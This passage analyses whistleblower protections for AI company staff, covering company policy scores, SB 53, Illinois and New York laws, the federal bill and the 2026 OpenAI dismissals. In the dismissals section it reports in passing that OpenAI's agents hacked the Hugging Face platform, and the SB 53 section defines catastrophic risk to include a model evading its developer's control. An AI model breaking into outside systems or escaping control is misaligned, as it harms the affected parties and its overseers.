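| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
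| List of forbidden acts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for honest mistakes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Protection for people who handle reports | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Monitoring for 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral scored 0 on all six, except that Alibaba got 2 for its list of forbidden acts.

A list of forbidden acts is useful because retaliation is often less obvious than dismissal. OpenAI's policy lists dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you". It also protects people who help a reporter, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct, but it doesn't mention loss of equity, lawsuits or blacklisting within the industry. The policy's general ban on retaliation should cover all three, but after 2024 OpenAI's staff have good reason to want equity on the list.

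OpenAI also states that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". Some exception is necessary, since reporting a concern shouldn't protect someone from criticism of poor work. But a manager who wants to punish a whistleblower will probably call the punishment performance management. A stronger policy would require someone outside the whistleblower's chain of command to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor review within a year of the report, and would require the company to show that it would have taken the same step without the report.

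Protection for honest mistakes is stronger. OpenAI protects people who report with a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It excludes only reports that the person knows to be false or misleading. This standard suits AI safety, where an employee may see one alarming test result without knowing what other teams have found.

OpenAI is much vaguer about what happens after retaliation. Its policy says that a person who retaliates may face discipline, up to dismissal. In the survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether policies also set out a procedure for investigating retaliation claims and specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement. OpenAI ticked neither, so it has not promised to reinstate a researcher who is forced out in retaliation.

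Retaliation can also come long after a case closes. OpenAI's check on reporters is optional, happens 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, and covers only certain types of case. It may not cover people who raise an AI Safety Concern. FLI's standard is active monitoring for at least 12 months after the investigation, and all nine companies scored 0 on it. A year is sensible because it normally includes a full cycle of performance reviews, bonuses and new equity grants. If OpenAI closed a case in January, its check would be over by mid-March, long before a bad review in the autumn.

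The companies differ most on disclosure to the media. OpenAI's score of 5 presumably reflects its EU appendix, which explains when the law may protect going public, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists media leaks as a form of misconduct. Google's score of 10 comes from its survey answers.

### At-will employment and the Digital Realty ruling

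Even a well-drafted guarantee may not bind the company. Most US staff are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it says so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Disclaimers that preserve management's full discretion are standard at US technology companies.

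Suppose a company fires a researcher for reporting a lawful but dangerous release. If no statute covers the report, the researcher has to argue that the company broke its own promise not to retaliate. The company can then point to the signed contract, which says that employment is at will and that no policy changes this. A court might still find the promise binding, but nobody could safely rely on that when deciding whether to report.

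The policy and the employment contract should both state that the policy creates binding rights and that these rights override the at-will clause. AIWI found no such language in OpenAI's policy, which also doesn't warn staff that its promises may be voluntary. Anthropic describes internal reports about breaches of its safety framework as legally protected. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for this, since a company can't make a report legally protected just by describing it that way.

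In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commission. An employee who reports only to their employer isn't protected. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of securities violations at public companies, but it mostly doesn't apply to private ones.

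The ruling could matter a great deal if a company misleads investors about a dangerous model, but it is irrelevant to safety concerns that don't involve securities law. OpenAI "strongly" encourages staff to raise concerns internally so that it can deal with them early, which is reasonable. But a good policy would state that employees who raise a securities complaint only internally don't have Dodd-Frank's protection.

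### How dangerous internal reporting is

The National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels. AIWI does not go that far, but the two SEC figures it cites seem to show that internal reporting is very risky. About 75% of award recipients had reported internally first, compared with 95% of people in documented retaliation cases.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 whistleblowers, 100 suffer retaliation. If 75% of the group (750 people) reported internally first, and 95% of the victims (95 people) were among them, then 12.7% of those who reported internally first suffered retaliation. Five of the other 250 people did, or 2%. The internal reporters' risk would be just over six times as high.

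This calculation is invalid because the two percentages describe different people. The 75% covers people whose reports led to SEC awards, all of whom eventually went outside the company. Many employees report internally and never contact the SEC, so the share of all whistleblowers who start internally is probably higher than 75%. If that share were 90%, the risk would be about twice as high instead of six times as high, and if it were 95%, there would be no difference.

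The origin of the second figure is also unclear. In December 2025 AIWI described it as 95% of retaliation cases documented by the SEC. A month later AIWI cited research by Kohn and colleagues for "over 90%" of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, a different set of cases. AIWI attributes the 75% to the SEC and dates it to 2021. Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, also leads the National Whistleblower Center. He knows these cases well, but he also represents people who complain to the SEC, and he recommends an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as the safest route.

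It is still reasonable to expect more retaliation against internal reporters, because an employer can only punish someone it knows or suspects has reported, and it learns who reported when an employee files an internal report under their own name. This is a stronger argument for anonymous channels, internal or external, than against internal reporting. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law may also have few outside authorities to report to, and only the company can quickly delay a release or fix a safeguard. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious is sound whatever the true rate of retaliation is.

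### The disputed dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination. Beiermeister told *The Wall Street Journal* that the allegation was false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The order of events makes retaliation possible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's policy also protects people who report discrimination, so if a colleague complained in good faith, the company had a duty to that person too. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind the complaint. Requiring an independent review of the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern would protect the employee from being fired on a pretext and the company from a false accusation.

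The dismissals that autumn involved contact with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) names the three researchers as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information OpenAI accused them of mishandling was about the architecture of its infrastructure.

The researchers deny the accusation. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he had worked with OpenAI's leadership and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable.

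Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They note that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea less than three weeks earlier. Koch founded AIWI and is a participant in the wider debate.

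Charlie Bullock, who has argued for stronger whistleblower laws, was more cautious. Nolan reports that he said California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside safety group, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgement until more facts were known.

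OpenAI's policy would not have helped the researchers much either, because the outside authorities it lists are all public bodies and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Meta 0, and Anthropic and Google 10, for protecting reports about AI risk to regulators and dedicated outside safety bodies. OpenAI's 0 does not reflect its clear protection for reports to regulators, but it is fair for reports to private safety groups.

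A company can reasonably refuse to let every employee decide which secrets to share with a nonprofit. It can also list which evaluators staff may talk to, what information staff may share with them, and who can approve sharing more. With these rules in writing, Korbak and OpenAI could at least have checked what he shared against a written rule.

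## What state laws and the federal bill add

A statute can give whistleblowers enforceable rights that a voluntary policy may not, because it binds a company whatever its employment contracts say. For most staff at the leading AI companies, the starting point is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which applies to every industry. It protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of state or federal law. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

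The state Attorney General also runs a hotline for suspected violations. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. It also does not protect contractors, as Karl Koch and Abra Ganz point out in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

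### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

One of those duties greatly widens the protection of section 1102.5. A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks state law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As METR points out, section 1102.5 protects any California-based employee who reports such a breach, whatever their job.

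SB 53 also gives special protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report any violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

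A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

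This threshold is high. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would do tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below $1 billion, and a human would direct them. An employee who reported the danger would probably need to show that the company had also breached its framework or made a false statement that SB 53 forbids.

The law does not require employees to wait for an accident before reporting a danger, although the San Francisco Public Press reported that it mostly protects them only after injury or death. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve harm that has already happened, but that list determines which jobs make someone a covered employee, and those employees can report dangers that have not yet caused harm. The newspaper also misread a clause on equity as limiting what a whistleblower could recover. The clause only means that a fall in a company's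 share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

A frontier developer may not use a rule, policy or contract to stop covered employees from making these reports, or enter into a contract that stops them from making reports protected by section 1102.5. This would prohibit an exit agreement that barred a safety researcher from contacting the Attorney General, but not one that only barred them from criticising the company in the press.

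Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company, and must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and on what the company has done. The law does not mention two-way messaging, but a company would probably need it to send updates to an anonymous reporter. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the reporter has accused. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, for example through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

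AIWI noted that OpenAI's January 2026 policy does not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly notices. The omission leaves staff uninformed, but SB 53 requires the company to do these things, not to write them into its policy. AIWI also praised OpenAI for seeming to let all employees report through its anonymous channel, which it called a broad reading of "covered employee". A court would not have to accept that reading if one of those employees later sued.

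The rules for lawsuits help employees. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This makes it harder to pass off retaliation as performance management. A court can also order temporary relief during the case, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover legal fees.

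*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) sets out AIWI's criteria for legislation. Some of these, and some of AIWI's criteria for company policies, are now legal duties in California.

| AIWI criterion | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers, for covered employees |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly |
| Reports to directors | Quarterly |
| Notice of rights | Required at all frontier developers |
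| No contract may block a protected report | Required, for covered employees |
| Channel independent of executives and lawyers | No rule |
| Appeal | No rule |
| Publication of the whistleblowing policy | No rule |
| Published figures on reports | Yearly from 2027, but only for reports the Attorney General has reviewed |
| Protection of lost equity | Not mentioned |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Not covered |

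### The dispute over the late amendments

The version of SB 53 that the California Senate considered in April 2025 protected any employee of a covered developer. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also included contractors and board members. Amendments in early September limited the special protection to employees with safety responsibilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the change removed protection from third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

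The final law gives the special protection to fewer people than the April version of the bill did, but it lets them report more. It lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The April version covered only dangers and false or misleading statements about them, and the final law added breaches of the company's framework.

The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy backed early drafts but objected to the narrowing. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage. That overstates the burden, since employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But they must still judge whether their job qualifies and whether the danger is large enough, and they find out for certain only if a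 court rules on it.

Ganz and Koch argued in November 2025 that SB 53 places too much of the burden on individual whistleblowers and too little on their employers. They cited an AIWI survey of staff at frontier AI companies in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it. The survey is weak evidence about staff in general, but the problem is plausible. In their guide, Ganz and Koch say that agencies that receive these reports need ready access to technical AI expertise. Luskin (2025) also criticized the law in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

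Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that AI companies worried about trade secrets and public embarrassment, and that if too many people were protected, some would abuse it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that existing law draws a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct, while researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a substantial danger.

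The trade-secret argument does not justify excluding contractors. SB 53 protects reports only to public authorities and to people inside the company, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. A contractor who reports to the Attorney General exposes no more than an employee would. The trade groups have a stronger point about clarity, because "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation, but US law already uses similar standards elsewhere. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal aviation, car and railway laws protect both employees and contractors who report safety hazards.

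### Illinois and New York

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, formally called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a covered employee in almost the same words as SB 53. Covered employees may report to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company.

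SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for disclosing any violation of SB 315 in good faith. The new clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect people who go to the press or the public. If courts agree, Illinois will protect disclosures about violations of the law more broadly than California does. According to BillTrack50's summary, SB 315 itself creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would presumably have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

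In Illinois, the duty to comply with a published framework begins in January 2028. From then on, large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. These auditors will see a lot of evidence about whether a company follows its own rules, but the definition of a covered employee does not clearly include the auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, seems to contain no whistleblower protection of its own. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the state would rely on its existing whistleblower law. Accounts differ, partly because the bill changed so much. The California Assembly committee's comparison from September 2025 mentions protections for employees and contractors, but cites an earlier version of the bill. METR's overview lists the same obligations for RAISE as for SB 53, including whistleblower protections,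 but doesn't discuss RAISE's whistleblower rules separately.

The omission probably does little harm, because New York's general law is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It protects engineers even if they don't work on safety and can't show that more than 50 people might be hurt. Ganz and Koch recommend New York's standard as the model for AI laws and treat California's catastrophic-risk test as a weaker alternative.

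### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would protect people in every state and would be less exposed to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn such laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. As Bullock and Arnold explain, the bill also covers security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's models or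 algorithmic secrets. The protection would apply to reports made to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem.

Under the federal bill, a whistleblower who won a claim could get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. As in California, they would only have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. They would generally have six years to bring a claim. The bill also says that its rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract". Exit terms like OpenAI's in 2024 therefore could not remove those rights, and a clause agreed in advance could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

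*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), published in July jointly with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, sets out AIWI's proposed amendments to the federal bill. One would remove the wording about a company's failure to "appropriately respond". Under that wording, a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The objection is a good one, because an employee may report a danger before knowing what senior managers plan to do about it.

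They also propose protecting anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would cover staff at outside evaluation organisations, who often have no contract of their own with the AI company. Other amendments would bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports, treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the company proves otherwise, and allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation.

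AIWI wants the bill to name equity explicitly because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. The bill would double lost pay but does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded the equity, a year's lost pay would be about $240,000 to $312,000, and doubling it would give $480,000 to $624,000, close to one year's full pay. The doubling would then do little more than replace the missing equity, without covering any rise in its value.

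Many AI researchers also depend on their employer for a visa, so if they lose their job they may have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would count it as retaliation if an employer withdrew or didn't renew a visa petition because of a report. Someone who made a credible case of retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. A state could do little about this because the federal government controls immigration status.

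AIWI's two July publications differ on whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go public. The proposed amendments would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. The guide by Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote the amendments, advises against such a rule because it would be unprecedented in the United States. The guide's position fits the bill as drafted and is more likely to win support in Congress.

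The bill had not passed as of July 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again to revive it.

### The contractor and the skipped test

The laws differ widely in how they would treat the agency contractor from the earlier example, who reports that a team skipped a required test.

| Law | Is the contractor protected? | Is the skipped test covered? |
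|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably against the agency, but doubtful against the AI company | Yes, if the published framework required the test |
| SB 53's special protection | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not as a covered employee | Generally not before 2028 |
| New York's general law | Probably | Yes from 2027, if the test was part of the framework RAISE requires |
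| Federal bill as drafted | Doubtful for agency staff | Not on its own |
| Federal bill with AIWI's amendments | Probably | Yes, as a breach of state AI law |

In California, skipping the test breaks the law only if the company is a large developer and its published framework, not just an internal plan, required the test.

The contractor's employer is the agency. Section 1102.5 would probably stop the agency from firing them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, because the section seems to cover violations by companies other than the employer. But the AI company could end the assignment, and the contractor would then have to persuade a court that the company was also their employer. SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not say whose employee the person must be, so a lawyer could argue that it includes agency staff who assess risks. The removal of contractors from the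 bill is strong evidence against that reading.

In Illinois, a report made in 2027 would have a better chance if the company had falsely claimed to have followed its framework, because the ban on such claims takes effect a year before the duty to follow the framework. New York offers the contractor the most, but only if they work there.

The federal bill covers independent contractors but might not cover someone whose contract is with an agency, for the same reason it doesn't cover many outside evaluators. Skipping the test also breaks state law but not necessarily federal law. Without AIWI's amendments, the contractor would have to show that the release created a substantial and specific danger and that the company failed to respond to it properly, and both are harder to prove without a test result.

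A full-time employee in California who knew about the skipped test would have much firmer protection for reporting it, even if their job had nothing to do with safety. A contractor who trusts such a colleague might therefore do better to ask them to report it. A self-employed contractor in California has even less legal protection than one who works for an agency, and may have to rely mainly on the company's promise not to retaliate.
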